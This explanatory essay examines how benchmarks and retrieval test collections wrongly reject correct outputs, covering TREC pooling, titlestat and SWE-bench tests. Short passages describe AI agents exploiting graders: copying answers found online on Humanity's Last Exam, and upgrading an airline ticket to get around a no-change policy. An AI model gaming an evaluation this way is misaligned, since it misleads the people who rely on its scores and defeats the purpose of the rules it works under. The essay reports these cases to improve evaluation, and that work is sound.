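# When Correct Solutions Are Marked Wrong: Bias in Grading Against References

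## How grading against references works and where the bias comes from

Grading against references means scoring a system by comparing its output with something people fixed in advance, such as an answer, a set of tests or a list of relevant documents. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have worked this way since the 1960s. Most benchmarks for language models and AI agents do the same, because a computer can easily grade any number of systems once the reference exists. But a reference rarely covers every correct output. When a system produces a correct output that the reference doesn't cover, the grader usually counts it as a failure, so the system's score is too low.

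OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a clear example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, read type hints. The programmer who originally made this change put part of it into a new function named `get_annotation`. The tests import that function, but the task description never mentions its name. If a solution handles type hints correctly but has no function with that name, the tests stop with an import error and the benchmark records a fail.

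An output like this, which satisfies the task in a way the reference doesn't cover, is a novel correct solution. Marking it wrong is a wrong rejection, or false negative. The opposite error, a wrong acceptance or false positive, is passing an output that doesn't satisfy the task.

### Test collections and pooling

Retrieval researchers compare search systems on a test collection. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) lists its three parts: a set of documents, a set of search topics, and judgments of which documents a system ought to return for each topic. The judgments take the most work. In the earliest collections a person judged every document against every topic, which is practical only when the collection is small. In *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment*, the last collection that Soboroff (2010) knew to have complete judgments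 dated from 1998, and its 60 topics and 43,000 documents already made about 2.6 million pairs to judge.

Pooling gets around the cost. At TREC, the annual Text REtrieval Conference, the procedure runs roughly as follows, with the typical numbers from the lecture slides *Test Collections*:

1. Assessors at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, write about 50 search topics.
2. Research groups run their systems over the documents and submit a ranked list of the top 1,000 for each topic. Such a submission is called a run.
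3. For each topic, NIST takes the top 100 documents from each run, merges them and drops the duplicates. What remains is the pool.
4. Assessors read every document in the pool and mark it relevant or not relevant.
5. A program scores the runs from these marks and treats every document outside the pool as not relevant.

Pooling greatly reduces the number of documents to judge. For the 2005 AQUAINT collection, which Buckley and colleagues studied, the pool drew on the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs. It could therefore include at most 2,750 of the collection's 1,033,461 documents per topic, or about 0.27%. The method relies on the top ranks of many different systems containing most of the relevant documents, so the mix of systems matters a great deal. Soboroff warns that a pool from only a few research groups is likely to be biased towards those groups' systems.

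Soboroff calls the rule in step 5 the pooling assumption and adds, "Clearly it is not true." Some relevant documents lie outside any pool, and a system that retrieves one gets no credit for it. Comparisons between systems can still be valid. According to Buckley and colleagues, pooling requires only that the relevant documents found be an unbiased sample with respect to different ways of searching. If every system loses credit in the same proportion, their ranking stays the same. Slides from CLEF, a European counterpart of TREC, therefore distinguish two properties of a collection: it is fair if it has no bias against the systems that built it, and reusable if it is also fair to systems that did not. Reusability is harder to achieve because a new system may search in a way that no pooled system did, although the resulting error has tended to be small on well-pooled collections.

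### What serves as the reference in AI benchmarks

The simplest reference is an answer string. Physics benchmarks often store a final formula and use a program to compare the model's formula with it. One problem in PHYBench, a physics benchmark, asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. A model answered P/(3√6), and the stored answer was (√6/18)P. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the program gave the model zero. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found this case by having physicists check recorded failures. Differences in wording cause the same problem. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) took correct answers to DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and rewrote them without changing their meaning. The official score, which counts overlapping words, fell from 100% to 77.2%,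 though the 95% interval for the drop is wide, from 5 to 42 points.

For code, the usual reference is a set of tests that the system does not see and that decide whether its submission passes. In SWE-bench, a submission must pass every test in two groups. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second pass on the original code and should still pass afterward, which catches damage elsewhere. The tests come from the same human contribution as the reference patch, the code change from which the benchmark's makers built the task, so they may be less flexible than they appear, even though any code with the right behaviour should pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers write such tests to validate one specific change, not to define a standard for every possible solution. Gorinova,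 Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position* that such grading is fair only if the task description is so specific that the agent has no real choice except to build what the original programmer built.

Agents that act in a simulated environment, such as an airline's booking system, can be graded on the final state they produce. The benchmark's author writes down what the database should contain when the agent has finished, and a program compares the actual database with that record. The agent may take any route to the expected state. This method can mark a correct solution wrong when more than one final state would satisfy the request. Suppose a customer asks for any morning flight under $200, two flights qualify, and the author recorded only one of them. An agent that books the other flight is marked wrong even though it did what the customer asked.

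Longer outputs, such as medical advice, need a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good response should meet. A grader, often a language model, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and these marks determine the score, as in the Chinese medical benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026). If a response handles the patient's problem well in a way that no criterion mentions, it gets no credit for doing so.

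Finally, a benchmark can show a worked solution to a model judge, a language model that grades another system's output. The judge is allowed to accept a different solution, but the evidence is mixed on whether it does. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a coding benchmark, judges that had the reference solution wrongly rejected at most 0.3% of correct submissions, about the same as judges without it. On implementation tasks, they also wrongly accepted fewer bad submissions (8.7%, against 14.3% without the reference). However, the comparison took a script evaluator's verdicts as the truth, so if the script failed a novel correct solution, a judge's rejection of it would not count as wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave judges a deliberately wrong solution to physics problems, and some correct student answers got marks near zero because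 they differed from it. The judges were deferring to the reference, which does little harm when the reference is right and the alternatives resemble it.

These five kinds of reference differ in how much variation they accept, but they all share a form of the pooling assumption, which is that anything the reference does not cover is wrong. A coding benchmark arguably relies on this assumption more than TREC does, because dozens of runs contribute to a TREC pool, while a reference patch is in effect a pool with a single contributor.

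### From grading errors to scores and rankings

How much damage wrong rejections do depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of tasks that a system truly solves. Let f be the rate of wrong rejection among its correct outputs, and g the rate of wrong acceptance among its incorrect ones. The grader passes a fraction 1 − f of the correct outputs and a fraction g of the rest, so that

observed score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

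Epidemiologists have long used this relation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges and credit the correction based on it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). They write the relation in terms of the test's sensitivity (1 − f) and specificity (1 − g). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes the same equation under the name "classical misclassification relationship".

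The two errors shift the score in opposite directions and cancel out when p equals g/(f + g). The observed score is too high when p is below that point and too low when p is above it. With f at 10% and g at 30%, an example from Lee and colleagues, the errors cancel out when p is 75%. Wrong rejection therefore matters more as systems improve, because a stronger system produces more correct solutions that could be rejected and fewer incorrect ones that could be accepted.

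VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports an audit by the company Datacurve of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Using a model judge on 30 random tasks, Datacurve found that the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct implementations and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If those rates held for every system, any system that truly solves more than about 26% of the tasks would score too low, and a perfect system would score 76%. Yet OpenAI gives 80.3% as the frontier pass rate on the public part of the benchmark. So either the audit overstates the false rejection rate f, or the 30 tasks are unrepresentative, or f is lower for the best-scoring system than for the systems Datacurve tested. In any case, f should not be assumed to be a fixed property of a test suite.

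Whether f is the same for all systems turns out to decide whether a ranking can be trusted. Rearranged, the formula reads

observed score = g + p(1 − f − g)

If two systems share the same f and g, the observed gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − g. For example, if g = 0 and f = 10%, systems that truly solve 60% and 66% of problems score 54% and 59.4%, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 5.4 and the order stays the same. Rubric-graded medical benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split criteria that bundled several requirements, then regraded six models on the same conversations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, dropped from 54.2% to 51.7% under one grader, but the ranking of the six models did not change. In ClinConsensus, a stricter grader marked fewer criteria as met for every model, and the order stayed mostly the same, though a few models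 changed places.

If f differs between systems, the better system can score lower, even with g still at 0. Suppose system A truly solves 60% of the tasks and has 2% of its correct work wrongly rejected, so its observed score is 0.60 × 0.98 = 58.8%. System B truly solves 66% but has 15% of its correct work wrongly rejected, perhaps because it tends to solve problems in ways the reference's author did not think of. Its observed score is 0.66 × 0.85 = 56.1%, which is 2.7 points below A's even though B's true solve rate is 6 points higher. B scores below A whenever it loses more than about 10.9% of its correct work. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not help, because it would make both observed scores more precise without moving them towards the true solve rates.

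f can also differ between systems because some saw the reference during training, which has nothing to do with their style of working. Such a model can supply details that the task description leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's reviewers had thought almost impossible. In one task, the tests pass only if the code has a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. Narrow tests reject less correct work from a model with such a memory than from an equally able model without it.

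Reversals also occur in real data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one model judge put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero by a wide margin, and those of a different judge put it 11.5 points behind. For the first judge, the factor 1 − f − g was about 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so its verdicts on Gemma's answers depended very little on correctness. The mechanism is the one in the formula, although this case involves wrong acceptances as well as wrong rejections.

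PHYBench comes closer to the pure case. Before the physicists' review, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. Afterwards, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 90.2%, Gemini 89.9% and Fable 87.6%. These scores are too close for the new order to mean much. The more important change is that GPT-5.6-Sol closed a 20-point gap with Gemini. Some of that change is an artefact, because the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt and removed the flawed ones, cutting the set from 100 questions to 87. But removing 13 failures would by itself raise GPT-5.6-Sol's score only to about 30%. The rest of the rise came with a new answer prompt and a model judge, which replaced the program that had rejected the rope formula.

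### Where the analogy with retrieval holds and where it breaks

The parts of a test collection and the parts of a benchmark correspond fairly closely:

| Retrieval | AI benchmark |
|---|---|
| Search topic | Task or question |
| Retrieved document | Answer, code change or final state |
| Relevance judgments | Reference |
| Systems that fed the pool | People whose solutions shaped the reference |
| Hole: a relevant document missing from the judgments | Novel correct solution |
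| Unjudged document counts as not relevant | Output outside the reference counts as a failure |
| Three recorded states: relevant, not relevant, unjudged | Two recorded states: pass, fail |

The last row is the main difference. The judgment file that NIST publishes with a TREC collection has one line for each judged document, ending in 1 for relevant or 0 for not relevant. If a document is missing from the file, no assessor judged it. The scoring program treats it as irrelevant, but the file still shows that it is unjudged. Since 2006, NIST's program has also accepted the code −1 for a pool document without a judgment. Anyone with a new search system can therefore count how many of its top results are unjudged before paying for any new judgments. A high count means the score may be too low.

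A benchmark's results don't distinguish code that breaks the program from code that works under an unexpected function name. Both appear as a fail. Almost every failure is unjudged, in that no person has looked at the output and found it wrong. Most of these outputs are no doubt wrong, so the number of failures can't warn us that correct code is being marked wrong. The import error in the pyreverse task would raise suspicion, but only for someone who read the log.

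Researchers who build on benchmark results therefore have to assume a value for f or measure it. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study in which the maintainers of software projects reviewed AI-written code, is unusually open about its assumption. It sent maintainers only the code that had passed the automated grader, counted the rest as failures, and stated that this assumes no wrong rejections. As a check, maintainers also reviewed 31 patches covering 27 issues, and the grader had rejected valid work for one issue (3.7%). With so few issues, the 95% interval extends to about 19%.

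## How information retrieval detected and measured the bias

By the late 1990s, researchers were scoring new search systems on TREC collections that those systems had not helped build. Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, tested whether such scores could be trusted, using the collections from the third, fourth and fifth TREC conferences. The pools had probably missed many relevant documents. According to Buckley and colleagues, who review the study, the misses were worst on topics that already had many known relevant documents. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, therefore came out too high. If assessors know of 100 relevant documents and a system finds 60 of them, its recall appears to be 60%. But if the pool missed another 50 and the system finds none of those, its true recall is 40%.

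Comparisons between systems nevertheless appeared reliable. Slides from NIST, drawing on Zobel and an earlier study of TREC-4 by Donna Harman, give the likely reason. The additional relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, although very unevenly across topics. When a topic was missing many relevant documents, the gap therefore affected every system's score about equally and left their ranking largely unchanged.

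Zobel also rebuilt the pools with fewer documents from each run. Taking only the top 10 made the collections substantially worse, but taking the top 50 did not. TREC's organisers afterwards treated 50 as the minimum for any collection they meant others to reuse, but this rule failed in 2005.

### The leave-out-uniques test

Even if the holes fall evenly across the systems that built a collection, they may not fall evenly on a system that arrives later. Zobel's way of checking this was to treat each pooled run as if it were the late arrival:

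1. Score the run with the full set of judgments.
2. Find the relevant documents that only this run contributed to the pool. These are its "uniques".
3. Delete them from the judgments.
4. Score the run again and note the change.
5. Do the same for every other pooled run, restoring the full judgments each time, and average the changes.

The second score is the one the run would have received if its developers had skipped that year's TREC and used the published collection afterwards. Research groups often submit several variants of the same system, which weakens the test. A document that two variants retrieve is unique to neither, so it stays in the judgments and the result looks better than it should. Buckley and colleagues therefore use a stricter form that deletes from the judgments every document that only the run's group contributed. Voorhees (2020), in *Building Reusable Test Collections*,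 also rescores all the other runs and records how many places the group's runs fall in the ranking.

Most of the published results use mean average precision, or MAP. For a single topic, average precision is

AP = (1/R) × the sum of P(i) over every rank i that holds a relevant document

where P(i) is the share of the top i results that are relevant and R is the number of known relevant documents. MAP is the mean of AP over all topics. A relevant document that the system never retrieves adds nothing to the sum but still counts in R.

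Because R appears in the formula, a hole changes the scores of both systems in a comparison. Suppose a topic has four relevant documents. System A ranks three of them at positions 1, 2 and 5, so its AP is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/4 = 0.65. System B ranks three at positions 1, 3 and 4, for an AP of about 0.60. Suppose also that only A retrieved the document at its second position, and that A was not in the pool. R drops to 3. A's score falls to (1 + 2/5)/3, or about 0.47, while B's rises to about 0.81 although its ranking is unchanged.

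On real collections the changes were usually much smaller. Using an older variant of average precision, Zobel found average changes of 0.5% for TREC-5 and 2.2% for TREC-3. The stricter test with MAP gave 0.8% for the TREC-8 ad hoc collection ("ad hoc" is TREC's name for its main search task) and 1.1% for the TREC-9 web collection. The changes were larger for cross-language collections, at 6.3% for TREC-8 and 8.0% for TREC 2001. Buckley and colleagues attribute this to low participation in some of the languages, which left few systems to find documents that the others missed.

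Researchers treated changes of 1% or 2% as noise because scores move by about as much when a different assessor judges the documents or the collection uses a different subset of topics, so a difference that small between two systems would not have meant much. Comparing the sizes is reasonable, but adding topics reduces only the noise, so even a small bias could matter to someone who averages over hundreds of topics to detect small improvements.

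### The run that exposed the AQUAINT collection

The AQUAINT collection looked safe when NIST built it in 2005. It had about a million newswire articles and 50 topics that NIST picked from earlier TRECs because systems had performed poorly on them. The runs in the pool were more varied than usual. Some involved people interacting with the search system, and several used judgments from the earlier collection. The pool depth was 55, shallower than the customary 100 but above the minimum of 50.

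Chris Buckley of Sabir Research produced one run, sab05ror1. Since the topics were old, assessors had already marked relevant documents for them in the earlier collection, Disks 4&5. For each topic, Buckley's system took the 250 terms that occurred most often in those documents and adjusted their weights until the query separated the old relevant documents from the rest. These queries reached a MAP of 0.90 on the old collection but only 0.266 on the new articles, slightly above the median of the pooled runs.

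The run supplied the pool with 55 documents for each of 50 topics, or 2,750 in all. About 405 of these were relevant documents that no other run had contributed, and no run in the history of TREC's main ad hoc collections had a higher proportion of them. Earlier runs with many such documents had usually involved a person removing irrelevant results by hand, and they tended to be among the best of their year. This run was automatic, used no judgments on the new articles and performed about as well as an average system.

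When Buckley and colleagues left out the run's uniques, its MAP fell from 0.266 to 0.202, a loss of nearly a quarter. The next largest drop was 12%, for a University of Maryland run. That drop was easy to explain, because the run was the best in the pool and users had extensively filtered its top documents. No other run lost more than 8%. The average change for the whole collection was 3.2%, not far above the 2.2% that had counted as noise for TREC-3, so someone who looked only at the average could have judged the collection sound.

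### How a fixed pool fills with one kind of document

To find out what the other runs had missed, Buckley and colleagues compared the relevant documents in the two collections. The words of a topic's title turned up more often in the AQUAINT ones. They defined a measure of this, called titlestat. For a topic T and a set of documents C,

titlestat = (1/n) × the sum over title words t of |C_t| / min(|C|, df_t)

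In this formula, n is the number of words in the title, |C| is the number of documents in the set, |C_t| is the number of those containing the word t, and df_t is the number of documents in the whole collection containing it. The minimum matters only when a word is too rare to appear in every document of the set. If a title has two common words, and 80 of the 100 documents in a set contain the first and 60 contain the second, titlestat is 0.70. The final figure is an average over topics and ranges from 0, when no document contains any title word, to 1, when every document contains all of them.

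The known relevant documents scored 0.588 in Disks 4&5 and 0.719 in AQUAINT. The AQUAINT value was higher for 48 of the 50 topics, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Other differences between the collections are harder to rule out. The AQUAINT articles were newer, different people had judged them, and Disks 4&5 also held government documents. Buckley and colleagues thought none of these was likely to matter, and pointed out that the documents in Disks 4&5 were longer and so should, if anything, have contained more title words.

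The Sabir run gave more direct evidence. Its queries came from old relevant documents and relied less on the title, and the documents it retrieved had a titlestat of 0.388, compared with an average of 0.600 for the other runs. The 405 relevant documents that only this run found had a titlestat of 0.530, compared with 0.719 for all known relevant documents. So there were relevant articles with fewer title words, and 49 other runs had failed to bring them into the pool.

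Most search systems rank documents that contain the topic's words first, so in a large collection these documents can fill the pool. Suppose 80 documents in a small collection closely match the topic's title. A system ranks those 80 first, which leaves 20 places for other documents in a pool of depth 100. In a collection ten times as large with the same mix, about 800 documents match the title, and they take all 100 places. Relevant documents that use different words start around rank 801, so no assessor will see them.

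The AQUAINT runs showed this pattern. In results for Disks 4&5, both the frequency of title words and the chance that a document was relevant fell steeply well before rank 55. In results for AQUAINT, which had about twice as many documents and three times as much newswire, both were still high at that rank. Many relevant documents must have ranked just below the cutoff, and they would have contained fewer title words than those above it. In her 2020 slides, Voorhees calls the documents that match the title a "swell". The early pools were deep enough to reach past the swell, but as a collection grows, a fixed cutoff falls inside it. The effect was as strong for topics with few relevant documents as for topics with many. Zobel's finding that a depth of 50 was enough therefore applied to the collections he had studied, but not to collections in general.

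### When every pooled system is alike

The leave-out-uniques test exposed AQUAINT only because one group happened to submit an unusual run. TREC's terabyte collections of 2004 and 2005, with 25 million web pages each, had no such luck. The organisers required every group to submit a run that used only the topic title as its query, and most of the runs were of that kind. Buckley and colleagues compared these collections with smaller ones:

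| Collection | Documents | Share of pool judged relevant | titlestat of relevant documents | Average change in leave-out-uniques test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 ad hoc | 528,155 | 5.4% | 0.688 | 0.8% |
| TREC-8 small web | 250,000 | 4.8% | 0.850 | 1.8% |
| AQUAINT | 1,033,461 | 17.4% | 0.719 | 3.2% |
| TREC 2004 terabyte | 25,000,000 | 18.3% | 0.889 | 9.6% |
| TREC 2005 terabyte | 25,000,000 | 23.0% | 0.898 | 3.9% |

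The 2004 result was a warning, but it had an innocent explanation. Scores were low in the task's first year, so small absolute changes became large percentages. The 2005 result looked acceptable, but the documents the runs retrieved were still full of title words at rank 100, where titlestat was about 0.8, and even at rank 1,000, where it was about 0.68. Almost all the documents that assessors had judged were also full of title words.

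The test provides little evidence under these conditions. It deletes the documents that only one group found and measures how much that group's score drops. When all groups search in the same way, they find mostly the same documents, so few are unique and no score drops much. The test also cannot detect relevant pages that every group missed, because those pages were never judged. A large drop is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a small one is reassuring only if the pooled systems differed from one another. The test cannot be run on a coding benchmark with one reference patch per task, because removing the only contributor leaves no reference.

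Buckley and colleagues concede that their case against the terabyte collections is circumstantial, since no submitted run exposed the bias directly. A high titlestat doesn't prove bias either. The small web collection from TREC-8 scored 0.850, so they searched it for relevant documents that had not been judged. They built queries from known relevant documents, as for the Sabir run, and had an assessor judge the first 15 unjudged results for each topic, which turned up fewer than one new relevant document per topic. The score seems to be high because web pages contain more title words than news articles do. This search was a better check than leaving out uniques because it brought in documents that the original systems had missed, but it needed new judgments.

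The bias should not affect comparisons among the pooled systems. If a new system beats the published results, the claim stands, because the bias worked against it. But researchers can miss an improvement that the collection is unable to measure. Buckley and colleagues gave the example of a system that searches for concepts instead of particular words. It might retrieve many relevant documents that no one had judged and score no better than the old systems.

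### Neural systems on old judgments

Within about a decade, such systems were common. A traditional system such as BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query. A dense retrieval system uses a neural network to turn the query and every document into vectors, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. A document can therefore rank highly without containing any of the query's words.

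In *BEIR*, a benchmark that combines many retrieval datasets, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) examined how this affects scores on TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus research papers that TREC assembled under time pressure in 2020. Its assessors worked in periods of less than ten days, which kept the pools shallow, although many different teams contributed. Thakur and colleagues ran nine systems on the collection and judged every document in the systems' top ten results that had not yet been judged, 980 query-document pairs in all, without knowing which system had retrieved which document.

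Their measure was nDCG@10, which gives more credit for highly relevant documents and for documents near the top. Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*, give the usual definition. If rel_i is the relevance grade of the document at rank i, then

DCG@k = the sum, for i from 1 to k, of (2^rel_i − 1) / log₂(1 + i)

and nDCG@k divides this by the DCG@k of the best possible ordering of the judged documents. A document at rank 1 gets full weight and the same document at rank 10 about 29% of it.

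| System | How it searches | Unjudged in top ten | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Matches words | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| BM25+CE | Neural network reorders BM25's results | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| DeepCT | Matches words, with weights from a neural network | 19.4% | 0.406 | 0.472 |
| ANCE | Dense retrieval | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| TAS-B | Dense retrieval | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |

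The neural system ANCE appeared to be level with BM25 on the original published judgments. It was 6.7 points ahead once the holes in those judgments were filled.

Fröbe and colleagues later reproduced the ANCE run because the original result files no longer existed. In their version, 22.4% of the top ten results were unjudged, and nDCG@10 rose from 0.652 to 0.735 after the extra judgments. The earlier study found almost exactly the same correction but a different number of unjudged documents. The damage was concentrated in certain topics. On those where more than half of ANCE's top ten was unjudged, its score rose from 0.207 to 0.357.

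Thakur and colleagues conclude that the pool favours systems that match words. Judging by their figures, though, how far a system's top results differ from those of the pooled systems seems to matter more than whether it is neural. DeepCT matches words and still gained 6.6 points, while BM25+CE uses a neural network and gained almost nothing, because it only reorders what BM25 has found.

The share of unjudged results also predicts the size of the error poorly. TAS-B had more than twice ANCE's share but gained slightly less. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) still recommends computing the judged share as the simplest way to spot a problem. If 80% of a system's top ten results are unjudged, its precision at ten cannot exceed 0.2, even if all ten are relevant.

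Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues had already simulated the problem in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020). They took traditional and neural runs from a 2019 TREC task, built pools from the top 10 results of about half the traditional runs, and used these pools to rank the neural runs. They then compared this ranking with the one from the full judgments using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. For document retrieval measured by nDCG@10, tau for the neural runs was 0.68. When the pools came from half of the neural runs instead, tau for the remaining neural runs was 0.84.

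Part of this gap may come from the size of the pools, since there were only 11 traditional runs to divide, against 27 neural ones. But traditional systems outside the pool fared equally well under both kinds of pool (0.77), so on this measure the smaller pools seem to have hurt the neural systems in particular. On another measure, which considers only the rank of the first relevant document, the traditional pools did badly for both kinds of system, and their ranking of the neural runs was almost unrelated to the true one.

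### The retest of TREC-8

The case for the older collections rests on *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022). They ran three neural systems of different types and two BM25 baselines on the TREC-8 ad hoc collection, which dates from 1999, long before current neural models. They pooled the top 50 results with those of 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pool, and NIST assessors judged the 3,842 documents that had not been judged before. Only 158, or about 4%, were relevant, and 18 of the 50 topics had no new relevant documents.

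The researchers then ranked all 134 runs, old and new, with the original judgments and again with the expanded ones. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.993 for MAP and 0.999 for precision at ten. Even with a tau this high, one run could have been badly underrated. A value of 0.993 means that about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed order, which could happen if a single run climbed 30 places. The positions of the new runs are better evidence, and none of the five moved by more than two places in the MAP ranking. TCT-ColBERT, a dense retrieval system, had found 23 new relevant documents, less than one for every two topics, and stayed at rank 96.

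Rankings on individual topics could still be wrong. On one topic where most automatic systems did very poorly, monoBERT, a neural system that reorders BM25's results, rose 53 places after the new judgments. Its average precision on that topic rose only from 0.002 to 0.019, so its overall score barely changed.

A more serious limitation is the quality of the neural runs. The researchers had trained the models on a different dataset and did not adapt them to the news collection. TCT-ColBERT scored a MAP of 0.221, below BM25's 0.252. A weak system finds few relevant documents, judged or not, so a better neural system might have found more unjudged ones. Voorhees and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely to change the result, because a system would be scored unfairly only if it found many unknown relevant documents and ranked them above most of the known ones, on many topics. Still,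 ANCE gained enough on TREC-COVID to overtake BM25, and the TREC-8 experiment included no dense system of comparable strength.

### What makes a collection safe to reuse

TREC-8 and TREC-COVID both drew on many teams, so the number of contributors does not explain why one held up better. The depth of the pool relative to the size of the collection may be a better explanation. TREC-8 pooled the top 100 results from 71 runs over about half a million documents, and its assessors made 86,830 judgments. But Lu, Moffat and Culpepper point out in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics* that there is no good rule of thumb for pool depth, because the right depth also depends on the variety of the systems and on how many relevant documents each topic has.

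People also helped find relevant documents for TREC-8. Thirteen of its submitted runs were manual, so someone had rewritten queries or looked through results. Of the 4,728 known relevant documents, 1,131 had entered the pool only through manual runs. To test whether neural systems could have replaced the human searchers, Voorhees and colleagues deleted those documents and built new pools without any manual runs. The new pools recovered fewer than 100 of them. TCT-ColBERT found 50, compared with two for a traditional baseline, but that was still far too few to replace the human searchers.

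Without those documents, tau for MAP was still 0.98. The manual runs were far enough ahead to stay on top, and the automatic runs lost little because they had not ranked the missing documents highly. The deletion mattered to only a few runs, which again shows that tau over a long list of systems reveals little about a single new system.

Narrow topics help as well. TREC's topic writers ran trial searches and aimed for topics with fairly few relevant documents, which a pool of limited size is more likely to cover. When there are more relevant documents than the organisers can judge, which ones they find matters a great deal. Voorhees describes a trial, on a 2017 TREC collection, of a method that has assessors judge documents from whichever run is currently yielding the most relevant ones. The method was good at finding relevant documents but sampled them unfairly. For one topic with 324 known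 relevant documents, a single run supplied a third of the relevant documents in the resulting judgments, at the expense of other runs. Voorhees concludes that organisers should aim for an unbiased set of relevant documents, even if it is smaller, but adds that no one knows how to prove that a set is unbiased.

The most informative sign may be the share of unjudged documents that prove relevant when someone judges them, which is how often it is wrong to treat an unjudged document as irrelevant. Fröbe and colleagues estimated this share for three collections by removing each group's contributions in turn. On Robust04, which uses the same documents as TREC-8, 4% of the documents that became unjudged were relevant, the same share as in the retest. On two collections of roughly a billion web pages each, the shares were 20% and 33%. On TREC-COVID, where the documents had actually gone unjudged,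 the share was 25%.

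## Deciding what counts as a correct solution

The rate of wrong rejection, f, is the share of correct outputs that are rejected, so measuring it requires first deciding which outputs are correct. For a search topic, an assessor decides document by document. The builder of an AI benchmark has to decide for outputs that no one has seen yet, and an auditor has to decide again for each surprising failure.

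### Five ways to depart from the reference

An output can depart from what the reference's author expected in several ways:

1. It gives the same answer in another form. The reference is 96.124991… and the agent reports 96.12.
2. It reaches the same result by another method. The agent books the right flight but looks up the customer's details after searching for flights, and the grader expected the opposite order.
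3. It reaches a different result that also satisfies the task. A customer with two credit cards on file asks to pay with "the credit card". The agent charges one card, and the reference names the other.
4. It meets the letter of the task but not its intent. An airline forbids changes to its cheapest tickets, so the agent upgrades the ticket and then changes it.
5. It exploits the grader. The agent finds the benchmark's answer sheet online and copies the answer.

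An output is correct if it differs from the reference only in form, in method or in which acceptable result it reaches, and failing it is a wrong rejection. An exploit is a failure. People disagree about outputs that follow the wording of a task but defeat its purpose.

The rounded number comes from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found rigid number matching, ambiguous instructions, and tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. After the fixes, the model scored 95%, although part of the gain came from a less restrictive scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent. A rounded number is correct only if the task doesn't require more decimals.

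Anthropic advises grading "what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't foresee. The exception is a task with rules about the path. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a customer-service desk whose policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return. Its grader checks the final database and whether the agent's messages contain certain facts, so it can wrongly pass an agent that skips the confirmation.

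Exploits also usually lead to wrong acceptances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. When the model could search the web, staff flagged runs in which it might have found the answers online, read those runs and regraded the confirmed cases as incorrect. The copied answers may well have been right, and they would satisfy someone who only wanted the answer, but they don't count because the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can work the answer out.

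### The upgraded airline ticket

The dispute over letter and intent is easiest to understand through a case from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In both benchmarks, a language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written company policy.

Because the grader accepts only one final database, Yao and colleagues tried to guarantee that each task had a single correct outcome. They ran GPT-4 Turbo on a task, read the transcript, rewrote any ambiguous customer instructions, and repeated this until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every task with a low success rate. But this procedure finds only the ambiguities that GPT-4 Turbo runs into, and a more capable model may reach an outcome that GPT-4 Turbo never did. The page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* on Princeton University's agent leaderboard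 now lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found the request to pay with "the credit card" in their own review of the benchmark.

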